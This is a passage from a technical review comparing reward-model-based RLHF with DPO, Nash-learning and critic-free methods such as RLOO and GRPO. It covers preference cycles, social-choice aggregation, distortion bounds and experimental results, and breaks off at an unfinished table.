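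The faster rate requires searching over small sets of features, which is impractical when there are many features. A practical estimator has a guarantee proportional to √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO applies only once n is around d² or more, and at those sample sizes the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The proof therefore shows that a reward can be easier to learn, but not that ordinary reward-model training benefits. In small tests with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, ordinary reward models did rank responses better than DPO's implicit rewards when data was scarce.

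Swamy and colleagues argue more broadly that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A learner can infer the reward for a maze from seeing that paths that reach the exit beat paths that don't, but to learn the policy directly, it needs data showing the best direction at every junction. RLHF first finds a simple reward and then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies.

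The argument that learning a reward first helps depends on an extra assumption. If the reward model and policy are networks of the same size, there are as many possible rewards as policies, so the number of possibilities doesn't make either easier to learn. Swamy and colleagues therefore assume that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions.

They tested this against other explanations on TL;DR, using DPO for both offline and online training. The online version drew 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. That reward model started from the same checkpoint as offline DPO and was trained on the same human comparisons. Online training did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they cut the number of comparisons.

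Both versions took the same number of training steps and used the same form of regularisation, so these factors cannot easily explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. Reward models also predicted held-out preferences better than policies trained on the same data, even for familiar kinds of summary, so better handling of unfamiliar text is not the whole explanation.

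Swamy and colleagues then predicted that the gap would disappear if writing a summary became as easy as judging one. With two-word summaries, online training added only about 1 point. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which is hard for a reward model to learn because it measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary.

Both predictions came true, but other explanations fit the results too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and DPO needs good coverage to do well according to Song and colleagues' theory. In the ROUGE-L test, any method that depends on an accurate reward model would probably do poorly.

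In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge one version of the argument. They prove that DPO's implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ even if the probability of a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the reference model almost never answers correctly, the trained policy's implicit reward can therefore rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the policy still almost never answers correctly.

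They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO's loss told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. However, the DPO-trained model never generated a valid route.

Razin and colleagues instead point to the implicit reward's reliance on particular words. Raising the reward of one response may not raise that of a paraphrase. Across six models, implicit rewards did worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrased or translated responses, but often did as well or better on maths and code. This reason for training a separate reward model depends on how the network computes its score rather than on how hard the task is. It is also compatible with Swamy and colleagues' view, because ranking answers well is a different goal from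 producing good ones.

### Conditions that favour each method

In these results, "RLHF" means the exact best policy for a learned reward, whatever algorithm finds it. The predictions below apply to PPO only if it gets close to that policy, and they assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Condition | Predicted advantage |
|---|---|
| The comparisons leave out responses that training could make common, and the reward model's scores are bounded | RLHF |
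| The reward model can express the true reward, but the policy can't express the best policy | RLHF |
| Comparisons are scarce, and quality depends on a simple pattern that the reward model can find | RLHF |
| The reward model is too limited to express the true reward, but the policy can express the best policy and the comparisons cover enough responses | DPO |
| Both models are limited in different ways | Either |
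| Both models are expressive enough, and the comparisons are plentiful and broad | Neither, so DPO's lower cost favours it |

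## Whether cyclic and conflicting preferences defeat a reward model

The theory in favour of first learning a reward assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, but real preferences can form cycles. People can also disagree, in which case giving each response a single score means deciding whose preferences count.

### How often judgements form cycles

Most published cycle rates come from language models acting as judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), three models compared long answers to the same question. GPT-4o's choices formed a cycle in 4.7% of triples, Llama-4-Scout's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash's in 15.3%. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistent choices in 10.8% of UltraFeedback samples for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for Llama-3-70B. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) reports cycles in up to 6.7% of samples for state-of-the-art judges.

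A judge that flips a coin for each comparison also produces a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. For the long answers, the coin-flip rate could be 50%, because Jahan and colleagues may exclude from their rates the triples whose first two comparisons don't form a chain, which they call untestable.

Much smaller errors are enough to explain the measured rates. Suppose a judge has a strict order but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A triple then forms a cycle with probability e(1 − e). An error rate of 5% gives cycles in 4.75% of triples, about GPT-4o's figure, and 19% gives 15.4%, about Gemini's. Errors of this size are plausible, since all three models disagreed with people's choices on 31–32% of pairs in the same study. Each judgement was the majority of three responses, which removes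 some random error but not a systematic bias, such as favouring whichever answer comes first.

*Voting with the Graph* treats cycles as mainly random measurement error and removes the comparisons that cause them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead suggests that a language model may follow one consistent ordering in some samples and another in others, so that pooling the samples creates a cycle. A cycle rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

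The evidence about people is thinner, and little of it concerns chatbot responses. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), 96.2% of 892 triples of written arguments were free of cycles. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) combined several crowdworkers' judgements of documents and found that over 90% of triples were consistent when every comparison had a winner, but only about 75% were when ties were included. People who can't separate A from B, or B from C, may still clearly prefer A to C.

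Those figures are for triples. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), five professional designers compared four AI-generated designs for each prompt, on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The majority's choices contained a cycle for 6.2% to 15.0% of prompts, depending on the criterion. In samples of the same size from other datasets, the rate was 10.7% for sushi, 14.6% for films and 6.0% for photo-style images. Five people who each ranked four items at random would produce a majority cycle 21.1% of the time. No individual designer's choices contained a cycle, so the designers' cycles arose only when their choices were combined.

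Some tests of preference models contain far more cycles than this. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built sets of 216 to 363 cyclic cases from UltraFeedback by switching criteria within a triple of responses, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. Success on such a set shows that a model can represent cycles, but does not measure how common they are.

At the measured rates, cycles do only limited damage to a reward model, because the best ranking of a cyclic triple still gets two of its three pairs right. With three responses per prompt and a cycle rate of 10%, the best ranking would disagree with the judge on one pair in 30. In Zhang and Ranganath's tests, reward models got more than one pair in six wrong, so cycles at this rate could explain only a small part of their errors.

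### Many responses and few labellers

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a cycle is almost certain once there are enough responses. They first show that some set of scores can order every pair the way the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They then show that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

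1 − e^(−poly(n))

where n is the number of responses and poly(n) is a positive polynomial in n. The theorem needs at least three labellers, each of whom ranks all n responses without ties. Their rankings follow a Luce model, which gives every response a positive weight. A labeller fills the ranking from the top, and the chance of choosing a response next is proportional to its weight.

The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses. If three labellers rank three responses at random, the majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%. If 300 responses are divided into 100 separate triples, the chance that no triple contains a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%.

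The chance that a set of responses contains a cycle grows with the size of the set. A language model can write an astronomical number of responses, so under these assumptions no reward model can order all of them as the labellers' majority would. But this doesn't show that a reward model is often wrong, since the share of triples that are cyclic stays at 5.6% in this example. Nor does it show that a reward model is wrong about the best responses, since the cycle may involve only poor responses that no trained policy would give.

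The Luce assumption weakens the result further. Under this model, a randomly chosen labeller ranks response i above response j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j), where w is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with each score equal to log w, so a reward model could describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles arise because a panel of fixed size, perhaps only three people, is a small sample of that population. For any given set of responses with different weights, the cycles disappear as the panel grows, so it is probably correct for a reward model to smooth over them.

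### What a reward model does with disagreement

Preferences can conflict without forming a cycle. If 60% of people hold one ranking and 40% hold the reverse, the two groups disagree about every pair, but majority vote still gives a consistent ranking. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't show that one score per response suits everybody.

Voting theory already has a rule that matches what Bradley–Terry fitting does with such disagreement. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against responses drawn from the comparison data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the fitted scores put responses in the same order as their Borda scores. At the best fit, the gradient of the loss is zero, which means that for every response y

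average of σ( r(y) − r(z) ) = average of P(y ≻ z)

where both averages run over responses z drawn from the comparison data. The right-hand side is y's Borda score. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher r. Munos and colleagues used the same fact to connect a reward model with win rates against a policy.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can set each response's score independently. When the scores are constrained, the result can be much worse. The same survey describes a theorem in which a linear reward model ranks one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

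Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the Borda rule with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins with 7 votes across all the head-to-head comparisons, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, even though three of the five people prefer blue to red.

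If every pair appears equally often in the data, the fitted scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

| Comparison | Share of people | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue beats red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |

With a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy under these scores answers red about 95% of the time. DPO has the same optimum.

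Red wins because the comparisons include green, even though nobody ranks green first. All five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green, so comparisons with green raise red's score more than blue's. Red outscores blue only when green makes up more than 20% of the responses in the comparisons, so blue would win if the data contained only red and blue. If a developer kept collecting comparisons from the current policy, the ranking would therefore reverse once the policy stopped producing green.

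Near-duplicates can change the result in the same way. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model often words one answer in many ways, and each extra paraphrase of green would count as another opponent. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but this requires choosing how to measure closeness. Exact copies don't change how the Nash policy chooses between answers, but near-copies can.

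Red may not be the wrong answer, however. It is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. The Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. For a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer, broad acceptability may well matter more than the preference of a narrow majority.

### Majorities and the number of labels per pair

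Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF works well in practice, even though it can overrule a majority, because developers rarely collect percentages like those in the table. If no pair gets more than one label, each comparison is a win for one side, and the reward model gives the top score to any response that beats all the others. The same is true if several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority verdict.

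A reward model fitted to such verdicts ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue wins two contests by majority verdict, red wins one and green wins none, so blue ranks first.

"Majority" means different things under the two labelling schemes, though. It means most people when a large panel votes on every pair, but only whoever happened to label the pair when each pair gets one label. Suppose we independently draw a random person to label each of the three colour pairs. Blue beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and red beats both with probability 40%, so red is slightly more likely to come first. The labels form a cycle the other 24% of the time. If one random person labels all three pairs, no cycle can occur, and blue comes first 60% of the time.

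A real reward model also uses the same weights for every prompt. If thousands of prompts pose much the same choice and each has one label, the network will tend to learn the average of those labels, which again gives the percentages and the Borda ranking. The single-label condition therefore probably protects majorities less in practice than in theory, and a majority vote on each pair is safer. But the vote discards information, because a 51% majority and a unanimous one produce the same label.

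### The worst-case loss in average utility

Even exact percentages don't record how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much users can lose as a result. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers x to y with probability

σ( s · (u(x) − u(y)) )

The number s controls how reliably users choose the response they like better. The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. At s = 5, a user picks the better response 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.2, and 99.3% of the time when they differ by 1.

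A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the worst possible population of users. The best possible distortion is 1, while a distortion of 3 means users could end up with only a third of the average utility they might have had.

Suppose 40% of users get a utility of 1 from red and 0 from blue, while the other 60% get 0.4 from blue and 0 from red. At s = 5, blue wins about 53% of comparisons. With only these two responses and no KL penalty, RLHF and Nash learning both always answer blue, for an average utility of 0.24. Always answering red would give 0.40, so the ratio for this population is 1.67. Another population that gets more utility from blue could produce the same 53%, so no algorithm can tell from these labels alone that red is better.

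Gölz and colleagues prove the following bounds for large s, assuming unlimited data. The KL limit in the last column caps how far the policy can move from the reference model, and the comparison is with the best policy inside that limit.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, at most of order s² | Can grow exponentially with s, or be unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs |
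| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About s/2 | About s/2 |

Nash learning therefore has the best guarantee available, which holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any mix of responses in the data. Without a KL limit, its worst-case advantage over RLHF could be as small as a factor of two, which is less alarming for RLHF than the exponential result.

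*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Haghtalab co-wrote, softens that result considerably. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those that the reference model writes. The colour example illustrates how this can happen. Red's high score comes from its wins over green. If green is common in the data but the reference model almost never writes it, the real choice is between red and blue, and the scores still favour red.

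When the two distributions match and the developer clips the reward to a fixed range, RLHF's distortion is of order s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When they don't match, the distortion in a representative case is of order s × B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log of the ratio of a response's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference model. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

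For text, the mismatch can easily be extreme because log ratios add up over tokens. If each token in a 100-token response is 1.4 times as likely under the model that wrote the data as under the reference model, the response's log ratio is about 34. For comparison, a response that is 100 times as common in the data as under the reference model has a log ratio of 4.6. Many different models wrote UltraFeedback's responses, so a policy trained on them may be far from the matched case. Collecting comparisons between responses from the reference model removes the mismatch, and is probably easier than changing the algorithm.

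Nash learning's guarantee is also hard to obtain in practice, because a preference model can be wrong about pairs that nobody has labelled.

Collecting more than one comparison from each person could help either approach. With only one, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of user, under some assumptions about the structure of their preferences.

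### Minorities under a Nash policy

Nash learning can fail to preserve minority views, although its supporters often present it as a way to do so. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the Nash policy mixes several responses if and only if no response beats all the others. In the colour example, blue beats both rivals, so the Nash policy always answers blue. Two people in five get their last choice every time, whereas the reward-based policy usually gives them their favourite, which is everyone else's second choice.

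They argue that such outright winners are rare. The probability that one exists among n responses falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2) with m = 3 labellers, and the exponent approaches −1 as m grows. But this result also relies on the Luce model and a panel of fixed size. Under the same model, with many labellers and a handful of responses of clearly different quality, a winner will usually exist and the Nash policy will collapse to it.

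A Nash policy that mixes responses can still ignore a minority completely. Suppose three responses form a cycle, and 10% of people rank a fourth first while everyone else ranks it last. The fourth response loses 90% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the Nash policy never gives it. RLHF doesn't solve this problem either. Xiao and colleagues show that it fails their group preference matching condition, which requires fairness across subgroups. A KL penalty preserves some variety under both methods, but this variety comes from the reference model and needn't match what any group of users wants.

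Another option is to train several reward models. Halpern and colleagues fit a small set so that their combined choices match the observed percentages. The system can then sample from the corresponding policies, show the user several answers, or pick the policy that best fits the user's stated preferences. Together, the reward models can reproduce a cycle, as the three groups did in the three-response example.

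This is worth the extra effort only if people fall into groups with distinct tastes. Zhu and colleagues found no such groups among their designers, whose pattern of agreement fitted a weak shared ranking with individual noise. They therefore recommend training a single model on that data, with labels that record how closely the designers agreed.

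## Whether PPO is still the right stand-in for reward-based training

A developer who trains on a single score still has to choose an algorithm to raise it. Most of the theory above concerns the best policy for a learned reward, regardless of which algorithm finds it, but many of the experiments tested PPO. If a reward model fails to represent a preference cycle, the error affects any algorithm that maximises its scores, whereas a badly trained critic only harms algorithms that have one. When PPO loses a comparison, the result may therefore be weak evidence about reward-based training in general, and researchers can check this by testing algorithms without a critic.

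### Other samples in place of the critic

The average reward of several responses sampled for the same prompt can replace the critic's estimate of the expected reward, because it reflects how easy the prompt is.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to RLHF, compares each of K responses with the rest:

A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other K − 1 responses)

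GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses the whole group's average and also divides by the group's spread:

A_i = (r_i − average of all K rewards) / (standard deviation of all K rewards)

Suppose four responses earn 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. Their average is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.5.

| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 | −0.93 | −1.4 |
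| 0.9 | 1.03 | −0.13 | −0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.4 |

All the tokens in a response share its advantage. RLOO's advantage is K/(K − 1) times the reward's distance from the group average, so leaving out a response's own reward only changes the size of the step. Dividing by the spread of the rewards, as GRPO does, matters more. If the rewards were 0.93, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.07, RLOO's advantages would shrink to a tenth of their size, while GRPO's would stay the same. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to four responses with nearly equal rewards as to four whose rewards clearly differ. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) warn that this can overemphasize uninformative groups, especially when rewards are continuous, as a reward model's scores are. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

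*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the advantage as the only difference between GRPO and PPO. But GRPO usually also puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas PPO and RLOO subtract it from the reward.

With two samples, RLOO raises the log-probability of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, in proportion to the gap between their rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that this is a weighted contrastive loss. Online DPO and online IPO do the same but weight the pairs differently.

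### Clipping with one update per batch

Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, because every token's probability ratio is still 1. If the algorithm samples a new batch after every update, clipping never has any effect. DeepSeekMath used one update per batch, so its GRPO was in effect a plain policy gradient with a group baseline and a KL penalty.

When Ahmadian and colleagues made two updates per batch, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it slightly raised the reward. Clipping matters more when developers reuse samples heavily. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), GRPO clipped more as the number of updates per batch rose, and with eight or more, training collapsed for most of the models. Asynchronous systems train on samples from slightly older policies, so their probability ratios already differ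 from 1 at the start and clipping can affect even the first update.

### The 2024 case against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that PPO is built to handle very noisy gradients, which are mostly not a problem in RLHF. Policies that start from random weights produce such noisy gradients that a critic's biased but steadier estimates are worth using. A fine-tuned language model, however, already puts most of its probability on a few tokens. In their Llama model, after the first token, the most probable next token had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had more than 90%.

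The table gives win rates for several algorithms trained against the same reward models. GPT-4 judged their responses against the datasets' own reference responses.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient with a critic, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| No critic, running average of rewards as the baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
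| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

With Llama, four-sample RLOO beat PPO by 32.1 points. But 20.3 of those points came from the change in the second row, which keeps the critic but uses it only as a baseline. Removing the critic added 3.0 points, and drawing four samples per prompt added 8.8. On TL;DR, most of the gain came from the extra samples, which also take longer to generate.

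The PPO baseline on HH-RLHF looks broken. With Llama, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for four-sample RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. DPO beat it by 30 points. When Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the same dataset with Llama 2, both people and GPT-4 preferred PPO. RLOO, with the same reward model as the weak PPO run, did slightly better than DPO, but a researcher who used that PPO run as the only reward-based baseline would have concluded that DPO easily beats reward-based training.

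### Reproducing PPO on TL;DR

Huang and colleagues also trained Pythia 6.9B on TL;DR, and their best PPO run beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. That is about the same as RLOO's win rate in the table and well above PPO's. GPT-3.5 judged these summaries, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But their PPO run sampled a million summaries, while the one in the table sampled about 307,000 (600 batches of 512), so it may have needed more training.

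The reproduction depended on some details that are easy to miss. Huang and colleagues give a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end-of-text token, because its reward would otherwise be meaningless. This also discourages rambling. Like Xu and colleagues, they normalise the advantages in each batch. When they also rescaled the rewards, summaries became shorter and their win rate fell, although the difference in win rate largely disappeared when summaries of similar length were compared.

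Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs still ended with KL divergences of around 50 and 85 and won less than 20% of their comparisons. Both had achieved a high reward, so the optimiser had worked. The reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. RLOO could easily have failed in the same way, so the failure is better evidence about reward-based training than about PPO.

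### When a critic is worth training

In 2024, dropping the critic looked like a pure gain. Wei and colleagues found that the answer depends on the batch size. They compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models, and described each method by two numbers. The alignment c measures how closely its average gradient points in the right direction, and the noise scale ν measures how much individual samples vary around that average. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is roughly

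c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but can't correct a biased direction. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses per batch, the expected cosines are 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000, they are 0.80 and 0.95. PPO has the higher expected cosine below 1,500 responses per batch, and GRPO has the higher one above that.

In the training runs, PPO's lead over GRPO disappeared at the largest batch sizes. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 or more. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

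How much PPO relies on the critic also matters, and this changes with response length even when λ is fixed. At λ = 0.95, the estimate based on the actual final reward has a weight of about 9% in the first token's advantage for a 48-token summary. For a 500-token answer, that weight is less than one in 100 billion, so the first token's credit depends almost entirely on the critic's intermediate predictions. A setting that suited short summaries can therefore be a poor default for a chatbot. Wei and colleagues instead raise λ for longer responses, which keeps the weight on the final-reward estimate roughly constant.

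The critic's predictions can be poor. Li, Yan and colleagues (*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, 2026) estimated the true value of partial answers by completing each one many times. The chance of success often jumped or dropped sharply within an answer, while the critic's prediction barely moved. They attribute this partly to training every token's prediction towards the same final outcome. For example, if an answer turns out to be correct, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 along the way have an average squared error of 0.31, while predicting 0.5 throughout gives 0.25.

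This can't be the whole explanation, because the true values still minimise the error over enough different answers. They also find that neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates, so training on all of them adds less information than it seems to. Their fix is to train the critic on only three well-separated positions per response, which cut its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the position, and improved the trained policies at both model sizes tested. Without such a fix, a flat critic gives every token almost the same baseline, which RLOO and GRPO can do with less compute.

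*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) also reports that methods with a critic learn more from each sample, and that a generative critic eventually outperforms a standard one.

These results come mostly from tasks whose answers a program can check. Wei and colleagues even gave their critics the reference answers or grading tests, which don't exist for human preferences. With a learned reward model for chat, Bhaskar and colleagues got better overall results from GRPO than from PPO. Chat responses are also single-turn, and both OpenAI papers used batches of 512, close to the sizes at which GRPO caught up on maths. A critic therefore probably adds little to ordinary preference training, though it may matter more for long agentic tasks.

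### Memory and sampling costs

| Method | Networks used during policy training | Networks updated | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, critic | 2 | At least one per prompt |
| RLOO and GRPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | 1 | Several per prompt: 2 or 4 in the RLOO tests, 64 in DeepSeekMath |
| Offline DPO | Policy and reference model, or stored log-probabilities | 1 | None |
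| Self-play in rounds, such as SPPO | Policy and its previous version, with a judge between rounds | 1 | Several per prompt: 5 in the SPPO tests |

Dropping the critic saves the most when the critic is as large as the policy, which *DeepSeekMath* describes as typical. The largest InstructGPT model had a much smaller critic, so removing it would have cut the number of trained parameters by only about 3%.

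Sampling 64 responses per prompt can reduce the variety of prompts in a batch instead of adding computing time. For example, a batch of 1,024 responses could cover 1,024 prompts once each or 16 prompts 64 times each.

Wei and colleagues measured the trade-off on the terminal tasks. PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computation, an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with 342. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time there, so a method that needs fewer samples can save more computation than the critic adds.

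DPO still requires the fewest computing resources when the comparisons already exist, though its online version loses much of that advantage. Self-play in rounds can at least generate and judge all of a round's responses before training on them, so the judge doesn't have to be in memory while the policy trains.

### Algorithms in recent open models

Developers of open models have largely moved away from critics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes reinforcement learning with GRPO, which has no critic. Wei and colleagues say most of the open-source community adopted it after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model also trained with GRPO. Direct methods are the other common choice for preferences. The Olmo 3, SmolLM3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3 recipes that Lambert lists all use one instead of PPO for their preference stage.

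Research baselines have changed too. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* uses RLOO for its standard RLHF comparison, with two responses per prompt and the default settings of OpenRLHF, an open training library. A new method that beats PPO may therefore not beat the method developers would otherwise use.

### Win rates within a group

Critic-free algorithms also make it easy to replace the reward model's score with a pairwise signal. Pref-GRPO (2025) uses GRPO but rewards each response by its average win rate against the rest of its group, as Swamy and colleagues proposed for self-play. It is therefore a self-play method with an ordinary policy-gradient optimiser.

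If Bradley–Terry holds, the change makes little difference. The four rewards above imply win rates of 0.29, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.71, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, almost the same as before. GRPO still exaggerates near ties because it divides by the spread.

The pairwise signal adds a way to train on cyclic preferences without picking an arbitrary winner. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and all three always beat D. A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3 and D has 0, so training makes the first three equally more likely and D less likely. Without D, each remaining response would have a win rate of 1/2 and an advantage of zero.

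The average win rate in a group is always exactly 1/2, because every win for one response is a loss for another, and SPPO subtracts this average as its baseline. The extra computation comes from judging. A reward model scores four responses in four passes, while a preference model needs six comparisons to cover every pair. For 64 responses, it needs 2,016 comparisons, or twice as many if the developer checks each pair in both orders to cancel the judge's position bias.

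## Tests of reward-based training against game-theoretic training

A researcher can test the game-theoretic approach fairly by keeping the optimiser fixed and changing only the training signal. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 came close to this in experiments on summaries, simulated robots and long conversations, but none trained a language model with PPO.

### Summarisation with Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues fitted a reward model and a preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, to the same 92,820 human comparisons of TL;DR summaries. On test pairs with confident human labels, the reward model's accuracy peaked at about 76% and the preference model's at about 78%. They then used each model as the signal for 10,000 training steps, starting from the same supervised model.

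The RLHF baseline was a policy gradient with a KL penalty but no clipping or critic. The Nash runs used the same kind of gradient, but the reward for each summary was its probability of beating an opponent's summary, minus 1/2. Sampling from Nash-MD's exact mixed opponent is impractical, so the team combined the predictions of the current policy and the initial model one token at a time. They also kept the mixing weight constant, although the convergence theorem requires it to shrink.

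A weight of 0 on the initial model gives plain self-play, while a weight of 1 gives a best response, trained only against the initial model. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, judged 2,000 pairs for each match-up, so the margin of error is at most 2.3 points.

| Method | Weight of the initial model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
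| Self-play | 0 | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| Nash-MD | 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD | 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| Nash-MD | 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| Nash-MD | 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| Nash-MD | 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD | 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| Best response | 1 | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The RLHF policy beat the initial model 99.0% of the time, more often than any Nash policy did. Plain self-play roughly tied with RLHF, and the best Nash-MD policy clearly beat RLHF. Two other policies, each trained against a moving average of its own earlier weights, won between 32.0% and 51.0% of comparisons with RLHF.

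The 59.8% figure is the best of many Nash results, so it probably overstates the method's typical lead. The margin of error covers the choice of summaries but not differences between training runs. As the weight rises from 0.125 to 0.375, the win rate falls by 8 points and then rises by 4, which suggests that training runs could differ by several points. The three policies in this range average 55.9% against RLHF.

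The best Nash-MD policy also beat each of the other 13 policies in the study, with its narrowest win at 53.0%. The 14 policies fall into a single order, apart from a few near ties within the margin of error. The results therefore contain no clear cycle between policies, and a single score for each policy could have ranked them just as well, though preferences between individual summaries could still form cycles.

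The best-response policy was rewarded only for beating the initial model, yet it beat that model less often than any other trained policy. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited errors in its preference model. However, the preference model also gave it the lowest score of any trained policy against the initial model, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that a policy that wins more than 90% of the time against a fixed opponent has little left to gain, so a small KL penalty can outweigh the remaining improvement. In self-play, the opponent improves too, so there is always more to gain.

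In tests by Munos and colleagues, the result depended heavily on the judge. Plain self-play beat RLHF by 74.1% to 25.9% under the preference model used in training, but the two methods almost tied under PaLM 2.

The researchers tried five KL penalty strengths for RLHF, four for the Nash methods, and nine mixing weights for Nash-MD. They say they did not tune either approach heavily, and that a fair comparison is difficult because results also depend on the quality of the reward and preference models. They present the experiment as a demonstration that Nash learning works in practice, not as proof that it is superior.

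### Control tasks with four kinds of preference

Swamy and colleagues used a stronger reward-based baseline. Standard RLHF fits a reward model and then freezes it, but they kept training theirs on new comparisons throughout the run. Freezing it partway consistently lowered performance.

The self-play method, SPO, rewarded each trajectory (a complete run of behaviour) by its win rate against a queue of recent trajectories. Both arms used PPO as the optimiser for a task with three discrete options. For simulated robots, both used soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for continuous movements.

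| Preferences | Optimiser in both arms | Result |
|---|---|---|
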